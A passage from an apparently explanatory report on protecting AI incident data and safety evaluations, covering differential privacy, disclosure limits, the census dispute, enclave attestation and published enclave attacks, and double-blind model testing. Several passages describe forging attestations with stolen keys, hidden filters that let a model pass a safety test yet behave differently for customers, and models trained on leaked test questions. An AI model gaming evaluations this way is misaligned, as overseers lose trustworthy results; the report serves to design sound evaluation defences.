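The custodian has to decide what the noise should protect. To protect a whole developer, it needs to know the largest count that a developer could submit. Counts have no natural limit, so suppose the five developers agree in advance to cap reports at 50. One developer can then change the total by up to 50. With an epsilon of 1, b is 50 and the standard deviation is about 71, which is larger than the true total of 63. The published figure would be useless, because it would be wrong by more than 35 half the time and negative about one time in seven.

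A lower cap reduces the noise but distorts the total. With a cap of 10, the standard deviation falls to 14, but A and D would each count as 10, so the custodian would add noise to a total of 30 instead of 63. The missing events would all come from the developers with the most events.

Better-designed noise would not help much. The true total is 63 with D's data and 22 without it, and that difference is both what the public most needs to know and what D most wants to hide. If readers could reliably tell the two totals apart, they would know whether D's data were included, which the guarantee prevents.

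The custodian could raise epsilon to 10, which would bring the standard deviation down to about 7. But D is an outlier, and Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a software vendor's summary of NIST's guidance, reports a warning that epsilon values above about 10 may not give meaningful protection, especially to outliers.

Alternatively, the noise could protect a single incident. One incident changes the total by 1, so with an epsilon of 1 the standard deviation is only about 1.4, and the published figure will be within 3 of the truth 95% of the time. Nobody could tell from it whether a particular event had been included, which might matter to an employee who reported the event or a customer whose conversation set it off. This would do very little for D, because protection weakens with each additional incident, and the limit for all 41 of D's incidents together is e^41, an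 18-digit number. The other four developers could still work out D's count to within about 3.

The same small amount of noise would protect a whole person in a much larger population. Suppose the custodian wants to know how many of ten million users had a conversation in which a model helped with something it should have refused, and the answer is 63,000. Each user counts at most once, so one person can change the answer by only 1.

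| What the noise protects (epsilon of 1) | True figure | Most that one contributor can change it | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, with reports capped at 50 | 63 | 50 | 71 | 112% |
| One incident | 63 | 1 | 1.4 | 2% |
| One user out of ten million | 63,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.002% |

The amount of noise depends on how much one contributor can change the answer, not on how many contributors there are. In a large population, the true figure is so much bigger than any one person's contribution that the noise hardly matters. If developers averaged 12.6 events each, as the five do, the custodian would need about 56 of them before the noise protecting one developer fell to a tenth of the total.

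### Noise that runs out, and who adds it

Epsilons add up, so if D's data go into four quarterly totals, each with an epsilon of 1, the epsilon for the year is 4. The chances of independent results multiply, so four factors of 2.7 become a factor of about 55, and the rival who started at 50% could end up 98% sure that D had contributed. Averaging shows the same effect, because random errors partly cancel out. If nobody's count changed during the year, a reader could average the four published totals and halve the noise, from 71 to 35.

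To keep the year's epsilon at 1, the custodian would have to use 0.25 each quarter, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 283. If it published quarterly for ten years at an epsilon of 1 each quarter, the total epsilon would reach 40. A single incident happens in only one quarter, so the totals for other quarters do not weaken its protection. The custodian would weaken that protection by counting the incident again in an annual total or a second table.

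Someone also has to generate the noise, and whoever knows the random number can subtract it. If the custodian holds the raw counts and adds the noise itself, the developers have to trust it with everything. If each developer adds noise to its own count before submitting it, they don't have to trust anyone, but the five errors combine and the standard deviation rises from 71 to 158. Alternatively, each of the three secret-sharing servers can add the full amount of noise to its share of the total, so that no server can remove the others' noise. The standard deviation is then about 122, and the protection holds as long as one operator is honest. NIST's 2023 draft guidance listed combining such noise with secure computation under future directions.

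### Checking a claim of differential privacy

A custodian could truthfully describe either of the first two rows of the table as "differentially private, with an epsilon of 1", but a developer's lawyer would probably assume it meant the first row. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), finalized in March 2025, is meant to help with claims like this. In announcing it, NIST gave the example of a software vendor that promises customers that no one will be able to re-identify people in a database.

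The 2023 draft arranges the parts of such a claim in a pyramid. The top covers epsilon and the unit of privacy, which is what the guarantee protects, such as a person, a company or an event. Two guarantees with the same epsilon are not directly comparable if their units differ. The middle covers the algorithm, the correctness of the code and the security of the system that runs it. The base covers who has access, who must be trusted, and how the organisation collects the data. Each layer relies on those below it, and the draft says that anyone judging a claim has to look at all of them.

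In the example, a developer should ask the custodian whether the privacy unit is a developer or an incident, how many releases the stated epsilon covers, who generates the noise, and where the raw counts are kept. The last question matters because noise on the published total does not protect a spreadsheet of the five counts on the custodian's laptop. According to the draft, a breach that leaks the raw data will "completely nullify" the guarantee.

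The draft also warns that differential privacy software is as easy to get wrong as cryptography, and advises using existing libraries. It doesn't give a correct value for epsilon, and Gary Howarth, one of the authors, didn't give one when the final version came out. He said there is no simple answer to balancing privacy with usefulness, and that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise.

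### Publishing less

With only five contributors, the custodian will probably do better to publish a coarser figure, such as "between 50 and 99", than a noisy one. A would then know only that the others had between 38 and 87 events, and the other four developers together could place D only between 28 and 77. The drawback for the public is that a rise from 51 to 98 would be invisible, while a rise from 99 to 100 would look like an important change. Dwork's beer example is also a warning that several bands or grouped totals can expose more in combination than each does alone.

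A yes-or-no answer reveals even less. The custodian could say whether the total was over 50, or whether any agent had broken into an outside computer system. The public would learn little about the size of the problem or, if the answer were yes every quarter, about the trend. Developers would also have an interest in setting the threshold where the answer was always reassuring. Four developers that shared their data could still identify the remaining company as the source of a "yes" if none of them was responsible.

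If the custodian instead publishes the first quarter's total a year later, A can still subtract 12 and get 51, but the information is less useful to a competitor or an investor. Publishing only an annual total also hides which quarter was bad. With either approach, the public and regulators find out about a surge in incidents later, when the developers may already have replaced the models responsible.

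The custodian could also withhold the total in quarters when it would reveal too much. Government statisticians have rules for this because many industries have one or two dominant firms. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005) lists the rules that American agencies used at the time. Several refused to publish figures with fewer than three contributors, a test the five developers would pass. Two agencies also treated a total as sensitive if one contributor accounted for 60% of it. D accounts for 65%, so neither would have published the total of 63.

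The report's p-percent rule measures how accurately one contributor could estimate another's figure. It assumes that every firm already knows its competitors' figures to within 100%, that is, between zero and double the true value. The firm with the second-largest figure, here A, can estimate the largest most accurately. A subtracts its own 12 from the total and gets 51, which is D's count plus the 10 events reported by B, C and E. A's guess at those 10 could be anything from 0 to 20, so its estimate of D's count will fall between 31 and 51. It can be wrong by up to 10, or 24% of the true 41.

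The statisticians choose a percentage, p, and withhold the total if the possible error is smaller than that. Written as a formula, they withhold it if

x₁ − (100 / p) × (T − x₁ − x₂) > 0

where T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest figures. If p is 10, the left side is 41 − 10 × 10 = −59, and the custodian can publish. If p is 25, it is 41 − 4 × 10 = 1, and the custodian has to withhold the total.

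This version assumes that A acts alone. The report also gives a more general formula for contributors that pool their figures. If A and E pool theirs, only the 3 events from B and C remain unknown to them, and the total fails even with p at 10. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles America's national accounts, assumed in 2005 that firms acted alone. That assumption is harder to make about five developers whose staff know one another and whose companies may be planning a joint standards body. A custodian that allowed for two of them cooperating would have to withhold the total of 63.

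Another drawback of the rule for a custodian is that the committee advises agencies to keep p secret, because firms that know it can make better guesses. Suppose A knows that p is 10 and that its own count is the second-largest. When the custodian publishes 63, A can conclude that the three smallest counts add up to at least a tenth of D's, so D had at most 46 events. Without knowing p, A could only have put the limit at 51. But a custodian with secret rules is hard to hold to account, and structured transparency aims partly to fix the rules in advance where everyone can check them. Differential privacy has an advantage here because its guarantee still holds when the custodian publishes epsilon.

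Withholding a number properly is also hard. If the custodian withholds the first quarter's 63 but publishes 187 for the other three quarters and 250 for the year, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction. The custodian would have to withhold a second figure, which the committee calls complementary suppression. A missing total is itself informative, because a custodian that follows the p-percent rule withholds a total only when one company dominates it. The public also gets no figure in exactly the quarters when one developer has a serious problem.

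For five developers, a quarterly band is probably the best of these options, because it would still give readers a rough idea of the scale on time.

### The dispute over the US Census

In the United States, the choice between adding noise and publishing less has become a political fight. The Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect detailed results from the 2020 census. MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting, explains that the bureau added noise to the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals that decide how many seats each state gets in Congress.

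Conservative groups objected, and America First Legal, which Trump's adviser Stephen Miller co-founded, sued to stop the bureau from using its methods in 2030 and to have the 2020 figures revised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026). The newspaper reports that $2.8 trillion in federal money depends on census counts.

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must instead coarsen figures by rounding, grouping or giving ranges, and may withhold them only as a last resort. The ban goes well beyond differential privacy. Dwork points out that it also covers swapping (exchanging records between areas), which the Census Bureau began using with the 1990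 census, and the noise the Census Bureau had added to its workforce statistics since 2002.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) justifies the ban by saying that adding noise led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. At a public meeting described in Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), the bureau's leaders also argued that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them. That is a fair point, since a reader knows what a range of 50 to 99 means but needs some statistics to interpret a noisy 57. A Commerce spokesperson went further and told NPR that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's figures, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples.

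Critics reply that coarsening cannot protect people without destroying much of the information. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that it would drastically reduce detail and that most political mapmakers would find the resulting data unusable. Johnson and Bowen say in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order takes the bureau back towards its 1980 standards, which the bureau had shown to be insufficient by simulating attacks on its own data. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data or both, and says the order has indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, the bureau's large yearly survey of households. The bureau's leaders said in August that no products would end,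 and they expect the first fully compliant five-year survey file in 2029.

The critics seem to be right about the loss of detail, since the bureau concedes that its new methods can reduce what it publishes about small areas and small groups. The evidence on privacy is less complete. Hart reports that the bureau still interprets its duty to protect individual answers the same way, but has yet to explain how it will measure the risk without the formal accounting that differential privacy provides. A demonstration product in 2027 should give outsiders something to test.

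The order applies only to those two agencies, but a custodian elsewhere would choose coarsening anyway for a total from five developers. If that custodian also published statistics about millions of users, a similar ban on noise would be a serious problem, because noise can protect each user while barely changing the results.

Both sides of the census dispute also face the question of who should set the level of protection. Hart argues that the bureau's staff long presented the choice of epsilon as a technical matter when it was really a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Michael Hawes, who chaired the meeting, similarly called the balance "inherently a policy decision". A custodian's programmers could easily make the same mistake by treating epsilon, the width of a band or the value of p as a purely technical setting. Each of those settings affects how easily D's competitors can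 work out that it had 41 incidents and whether the published figure is useful to everyone else.

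## How an enclave keeps its operator out, and how enclaves have been broken

Secret sharing suits the five developers' total, but it can be far too slow for other jobs. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) put the time needed to run a language model under cryptographic protection alone at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). An enclave, a sealed area inside a computer, runs ordinary software at close to normal speed.

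A custodian could use an enclave to do more than add up the developers' counts. A program inside it could take their logs, apply the same definition of a single event to all five companies, and publish only a band such as "between 50 and 99". But the developers would have to trust the chip and its manufacturer, and attacks published since 2024 show that they would also have to trust whoever can get at the machine.

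### From power-on to shutdown

If the custodian rents a server for this program from a cloud company, that company is the operator. It controls the building, the power and the host software, which divides the server into virtual machines (simulated computers that share the same hardware). On an ordinary server, this control lets an administrator read everything. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX shield a whole virtual machine from the host software, while Intel's older SGX shields a single program. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain AMD's version in detail in *AMD SEV-SNP* and say that the others differ mostly in naming and firmware details.

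The factory burns unique secrets into every chip. A small security processor on the same silicon starts up before the main processor. It derives a private signing key from those secrets and from the version numbers of the chip's firmware, its built-in software. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine AMD chip.

Including the version numbers should stop an operator from installing old, flawed firmware and passing it off as new. Shen and Qin (2026) explain the method in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. The chip hashes its secret, turning it into a fixed-length fingerprint that nobody can work backwards from. It then hashes the result repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. Version 5 gets the value after 250 rounds, and version 6 gets the value after 249. Hashing version 6's value once more gives version 5's,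 but a thief who has version 5's value cannot work out version 6's.

When the virtual machine starts, the security processor generates a new random key for it. The memory controller, which is also on the chip, uses this key to encrypt everything the virtual machine writes to main memory. The host software never gets the key, so it can read only encrypted data. To stop the host from moving encrypted pages around or replacing one with an older copy, the hardware keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and checks the table whenever software uses the memory.

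The operator can still see when the virtual machine pauses, how long it takes, and anything it sends to a disk or network, so the program has to encrypt its own files and messages. The operator can also switch the machine off. If D were the operator, it could stop the total from coming out even if it could not read anyone's logs.

While the host loads the virtual machine's first software, the security processor measures it. For each page of memory it computes

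new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because each digest goes into the next, changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order produces a different final digest. The digest typically covers the start-up firmware, the core of the operating system and its settings. It does not cover software that the virtual machine loads later, so each layer has to measure the next before running it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) uses such a chain of measurements to test private AI models inside enclaves.

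The program can then ask the security processor for an attestation, a signed report of about a kilobyte. It contains the measurement, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging, which would let the host read the memory, is off. Duddu and He reduce the idea to one formula:

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is the chip's private key, σ is the signed result, and the nonce is a random number chosen by the checker. Developer A sends a nonce, receives the report, and checks the signature against the expected code and its own nonce. An operator that has swapped the program since last month cannot reuse last month's report, because that report contains the wrong nonce.

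A also needs to know that its connection ends inside the enclave, without the operator in between. The program therefore creates a new pair of encryption keys when it starts and puts a hash of the public key in a part of the report that can hold any data it chooses. If A uses that public key to set up its connection, only the measured program can read what A sends.

A should send its logs only if the whole report passes its checks. It needs to confirm that the certificates lead back to a copy of AMD's root certificate that it already held, that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate, that the firmware is recent enough, that debugging is off and that the measurement is right. Each developer does this for itself, so none of them has to take the custodian's word. AMD also lets the owner of a virtual machine sign the expected measurement in advance, and the security processor will then not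 start a machine whose measurement differs.

When the program has published its band, the virtual machine shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key. Any scrambled data left in main memory is then unreadable, as are files the program encrypted with keys it kept only in protected memory. If a court ordered the cloud company or the custodian the next day to hand over the logs, neither would have a readable copy.

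### Why the developers need to rebuild the software

The measurement is only a string of digits. If the custodian just gives the developers the expected string, the developers can confirm that the same program runs every quarter, but they don't know what it does. An enclave would also attest to a program that sent D's logs to outsiders. The developers need to read the program's source code, and they need evidence that this source code produced the software in the enclave.

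The second requirement is hard to meet. A compiler turns source code into software that a machine can run, and compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files. The compiler may insert the time of day, for example, or fetch a newer version of a library. A one-byte difference changes the measurement completely, so a developer who compiled the published code and got a different measurement could not tell whether the cause was harmless or malicious.

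A reproducible build removes these variations, so everyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. Developer A can then compile the code itself, calculate the measurement and compare it with the report. A smaller developer could leave this to an auditor or even a competitor. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Someone still has to read the code carefully, because a reproducible program can have bugs, and attestation describes only the software at launch, not whether an attacker has since exploited a bug.

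Even Google has not fully achieved this. Trask and colleagues tested one of Google's models on Google's own cloud service. The source code of the enclave's operating system was public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the builds because each build requires private signing keys as an input. The team also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation, so the outside evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing. The team acknowledges both problems and plans to revisit them.

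### Graphics chips and the cost in speed

Large AI models run on graphics chips (GPUs), so these need protection as well as the main processor. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, a GPU starts in a protected state and works with the enclave on the main processor. The system encrypts data and commands sent between the processor and the GPU, and traffic between GPUs. A user checks one report for the virtual machine and another for the GPU.

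In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows a model down. They ran each test with and without protection on the same server, which had an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| One GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
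| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers (256 tokens) | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

With one GPU, most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the way software sends commands and reads back results. A command takes about 16 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. A test program that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation ran 2.4 times slower, but bundling the commands cut the slowdown to 4%. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them causes a larger slowdown, which software cannot remove. The effect is greatest while the model reads its input, so it adds proportionally less time when the answer is long. A custodian that used a model to read long incident reports and answer yes or no might lose 10% or more of the model's performance.

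Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they did not test whether the protection holds. NVIDIA, which also has an interest in the result, reports similarly small slowdowns. Even the largest slowdown in the table is far smaller than that of running a model with cryptography alone, so speed is unlikely to be a custodian's main objection to enclaves.

### What the developers still have to trust

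Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to see inside an enclave or fake its results. This is a non-collusion assumption, like the one behind secret sharing. With secret sharing, though, the developers can help choose the organisations that run the servers. Very few companies make suitable chips, and those companies also want to sell them to AI developers and cloud providers.

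The chip maker also has to be competent. Asad and colleagues write that a user of SEV-SNP must trust, among other things, that AMD has put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys safe, and has written firmware without exploitable flaws. They argue that this is still better than trusting a cloud company's entire staff and software, because the user depends on fewer people and can state the assumptions exactly. But relying on AMD also concentrates the risk, since one mistake there could expose every custodian that uses its chips.

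Nobody outside the chip maker can check the lowest layers of software, because the firmware is closed-source and can't be verified through reproducible builds. Trask and colleagues think this risk is limited because a chip cannot misreport its firmware version and every customer has the same firmware, so an operator can't use the firmware to target one victim. But Shen and Qin have shown that an attacker can make one generation of AMD chips misreport their firmware version.

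An enclave's security also depends on the service that checks its attestations. Developers who fetch AMD's root certificate over the network each time could receive a fake, so they should keep their own copy. They should also check attestations themselves or have someone other than the host do it, because a host that verifies its own enclave could report a false result.

An enclave can also leak information through side channels, such as a program's timing and its pattern of memory use. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to research that traced memory use in Intel's TDX virtual machines from the host. AMD considers these techniques known and outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent, and recommends writing code whose timing does not depend on secrets. That is practical for a program that adds five numbers, but probably much harder for one that runs a language model.

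The most awkward dependency is on whoever physically hosts the machine. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a cloud company that attacks through the host software, but depends on that company not tampering with the running hardware, even though one company typically controls both.

### The published breaks

Researchers and AMD have described at least eight relevant flaws or attacks.

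| Attack or flaw | What the attacker needs | Products affected | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Physical access | AMD SEV-SNP | Start-up memory check, which the attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Physical access and privileged control of the software | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Both call it out of scope. Intel suggests an extra protection mode on newer chips |
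| WireTap | Physical access | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through them, NVIDIA's mode | No fix planned |
| Fabricked | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 3, 4 and 5 processors | Firmware updates |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Control of the host's software and firmware | First-generation SEV-SNP processors (EPYC Milan) | Security notice, with a fix for the initial flaw |
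| Stack pointer flaw | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Mitigations released |
| Security processor flaw (August 2026 notice) | Physical access | Several generations of AMD EPYC | Firmware updates, although AMD calls it out of scope |

BadRAM undermined the way SEV-SNP protects memory. In 2025, researchers published three more attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel says that Battering RAM let attackers read and write SGX-protected memory at will, and that both it and WireTap could be used to attack SGX's attestation keys. Intel also says its memory encryption was never meant to resist attackers with physical access to the hardware, and it declined to list Battering RAM or WireTap in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD declines to fix Battering RAM on the same grounds in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. SecurityWeek reports that neither Battering RAM nor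 WireTap worked on the newer DDR5 memory, which the latest enclaves use.

The TEE.fail attack worked on DDR5. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their setup from second-hand equipment for under $1,000 and say a hobbyist could do the same. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack takes three minutes, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

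Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date status, which let them sign convincing reports for enclaves that did not exist. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected work, by presenting a report from a different computer. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix this weakness, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and, for Intel, SC Media. Intel told the researchers that it could not repair existing chips with an update. Its earlier chips for personal computers had stronger memory protection but covered only 512 megabytes. This weakness arose because Intel gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte on servers. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it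 unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Attacks that need no physical access are in one way more serious, because these products are meant to withstand a hostile host. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious cloud host could use Fabricked to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and to forge attestations, and that the attack worked every time. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about it in August 2025, and AMD published its guidance in April 2026. During those eight months, even a customer who properly checked every attestation would have had no public warning that a host could forge one.

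Shen and Qin's attack extracts the secret burned into the chip at the factory, which lets the attacker sign a report claiming any firmware version. They reported it to AMD in two parts, in January and April 2026. In 2021, AMD had already released a mitigation for the flaw behind the first part, but the attack still works against a chip that reports up-to-date firmware. Because the secret is part of the hardware, an update would not replace a stolen one.

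The other two flaws show how AMD treats software and physical attacks. In *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, AMD accepts that malicious host software could interfere with a protected virtual machine, and says it has released mitigations. The flaw described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD released updates for this flaw as an extra precaution, and a setting in the attestation report is associated with the fix. AMD therefore sometimes fixes physical flaws when it can do so in firmware, but it has not promised to.

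### Whose building the machine is in

The chip makers' position is reasonable when a business rents a server from a cloud company that has no interest in the business's data, but it is much less reassuring when the company under examination owns the building that houses the server.

Suppose the custodian's program runs in D's data centre. D has physical access, controls the operating system and can easily afford $1,000. With a stolen key, D could present a valid attestation for the custodian's program while running a different one that counts 4 events instead of 41. If the enclave held an outside evaluator's secret test questions, D could read those too. An attestation from a machine in D's building is therefore weak evidence that D has not cheated deliberately.

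An enclave there would still protect the questions from D's ordinary employees, from accidental logging and from many remote intruders. To cheat, D's staff would have to buy equipment, tamper with a server and keep quiet about it. Some companies might do that, but it is a much bigger step than opening a file, and a whistleblower could expose it.

Physical attacks are less worrying when a cloud company is the host. The company would risk its business by helping one customer cheat another, and a hacker who cannot enter the building cannot use the attack equipment. Attacks like Fabricked matter more because they require only control of the host's software, which a dishonest administrator or an intruder might have. Firmware updates deal with those attacks once researchers have found them.

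However, a stolen key can be used elsewhere. D could claim that the program was running at a cloud company while running it on a compromised server of its own. The attestation would not reveal this, because it shows that a chip is genuine but not where the machine is (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*).

Putting the machine in the custodian's offices would only reverse the problem, because the custodian could then extract the developers' logs, which the enclave was supposed to keep the custodian from seeing.

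### Reducing the risk

Ideally, the machine's host would have no stake in the result, but such hosts are hard to find. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), customers can rent SEV-SNP machines from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and TDX machines from Microsoft and Google. Google is an AI developer, and all three companies want AI developers as customers. A university data centre might be more neutral, though its physical security may be weaker.

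The developers also need evidence that the machine is where the host says it is. In Sakurai's solution, the host records the unique identifier of each of its chips and signs a certificate for it. When a developer checks an attestation, it also checks that the chip identifier matches one of the host's certificates. An attestation from D's basement would fail this check even if D had signed it with a stolen key, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The host can cancel a certificate immediately if it sells a machine or suspects tampering.

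Sakurai compares this with several alternatives. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements use much the same idea but cover only Intel products. AMD gives each registered cloud company a signing key that identifies it, but this scheme works only for SEV-SNP, and it is unclear whether other organisations can use it. Rezabek and colleagues combine evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data centre, using an additional security chip in the server. Sakurai objects that the extra chip has its own weaknesses and takes roughly a third to half a second to respond.

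The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members may visit the site or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each new machine. Sakurai considers this costly compared with letting each host issue its own certificates. The extra cost may be justified for AI safety data, because five competing developers have little reason to accept one host's word. Each developer could send someone to watch the installation.

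All of these methods depend on the people guarding the room. Sakurai's method explicitly does not cover an organisation that manages its site badly, or hardware that someone tampered with before delivery. The custodian could add seals, cameras and a locked cage that opens only when representatives of both the developers and the custodian are present. These measures might not stop a determined insider, but they would probably leave evidence of an attack, whereas operators who secretly pool their shares in a secret-sharing scheme leave none.

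Developers should also set a minimum firmware version and refuse to send data to a machine that reports an older one. For AMD machines, Asad and colleagues recommend checking that the start-up memory check has finished and that the necessary mitigations are in place. They also suggest requiring ciphertext hiding, a feature of newer chips that stops the host software from seeing even the encrypted data. Minimum versions would exclude machines without the Fabricked update, but they do not help against Shen and Qin's attack, because the attacker can claim any version. The safest response to that attack is to reject all Milan machines. No minimum version protects against flaws that are still secret.

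The custodian could also combine enclaves with secret sharing, so that no single chip maker's mistake exposes the data. Each developer would split its count into two shares and send one to an Intel enclave and the other to an AMD enclave. An attacker using Fabricked would get only the AMD share, which is useless alone. TEE.fail affects both makers' products, and the second chip maker adds little if one person can reach both machines, so the machines should also be in different buildings with different hosts.

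This works for a total because each enclave can add the shares it holds. It is much less useful for logs. A developer could encrypt its logs and split the key between the two enclaves, but one of them would have to reassemble the key before any program could read the logs. Anyone who had broken that enclave would then see all the logs. The same problem applies to a language model, which has to process its input unencrypted inside an enclave.

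## Testing a private model on private questions inside an enclave

A custodian can also use an enclave to test a model. Suppose it has written 400 questions that check whether a model will help with a cyberattack, and it wants to know how often D's newest model does. D won't hand over the model's weights, and the custodian doesn't want D to see the questions. On an ordinary computer, one of them would have to reveal what it wants to keep private.

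If the custodian sends its questions over the internet, as D's customers do, D's servers receive them as plain text. D can promise not to store them, but the custodian has to trust that promise, and even an honest company can accidentally train on stored questions. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others, who in 2024 found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined. A leak is especially harmful to a safety test, because the model might learn to refuse those 400 questions and still answer an attacker who asks different ones.

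If D hands over its weights instead, the custodian can test the model in private. Evaluators already do this with models whose weights are public. For other advanced models, Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted weights so that it could keep its questions secret. Evaluators who do get this access are often less independent, because, according to Trask and colleagues, they usually have close ties to the developer and some are its employees.

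In a double-blind evaluation, the questions and the weights meet inside an enclave, and neither side sees what the other has brought.

### From mock assets to shutdown

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a procedure that the non-profit OpenMined first tried in 2024. Its free software, PySyft, passes code, approvals and results between the two sides. For the custodian and D, it would work like this:

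1. **Mock assets.** D supplies a fake model that takes in and returns text in the same format as the real one. The custodian supplies invented questions. Programmers on both sides can then write and debug their code without touching anything secret.
2. **Submitting code.** The custodian submits a program that puts each question to the model and counts the failures. It attaches rules about which data the program may use, how it may run and who receives the result.
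3. **Approval.** Each side reads the code and approves or rejects it. D can't see the real questions, so it approves the procedure without knowing what the test asks.
4. **Checking the attestation.** Each side checks the chip's signed statement to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
5. **Uploading.** D sends its weights and the custodian sends its questions, both encrypted.
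6. **The run.** The enclave runs the approved program and nothing else.
7. **The result.** The enclave releases only what the rules allow, such as "24 failures out of 400".
8. **Shutdown.** The enclave shuts down, leaving no readable copy of the weights or the questions.

In the 2026 version, the two sides check the attestation before uploading anything, then send their code and secret assets together. The enclave runs only after both sides approve. One side rents the enclave, which lets that side switch it off but gives it no other privilege. It would make sense for the custodian to rent it, so that D could not end a test it expected to fail, though D could still refuse to approve the test.

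### Hiding code as well as data

D's code for running the model may reveal how the model is built, and the custodian's grading code may reveal what the custodian is looking for. Each side would like to hide some of its code, but the procedure depends on each reading the other's, because a single hidden line in D's code could send the questions to D.

Trask and colleagues' solution works because even a secret program consists of ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, which public software libraries supply. D can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code, provided those parts use only functions on an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave or write data anywhere it could leak from. A tool called syft-restrict checks the blacked-out parts, and the custodian receives the remaining code with signed confirmation that the hidden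 parts passed. The custodian can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

The approved list limits where data can go, but not what the hidden code does with it. Using only permitted arithmetic, D could add a filter that refuses anything resembling a question about cyberattacks. The model would then score well in the test and behave differently for customers. The custodian needs separate evidence that the system it tested is the one D sells.

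The result can also leak secrets. Suppose the custodian's hidden grading code could read D's weights and disguise part of them as a score. A score between 0 and 400 has only 401 possible values, so it can carry less than nine bits, about as much as one letter of text. The full answers to 400 questions could carry hundreds of thousands of letters. If D received those answers, it could probably work out most of the questions. Both sides therefore have reason to agree on a short result and to limit how often they repeat the test, since every run releases a little more information.

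### The 2024 rehearsal

In 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The test used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's secret questions. Each organisation kept its real and mock assets on its own server. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation.

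With everyone on a call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Sending the assets to the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing, reading and approving the computation.

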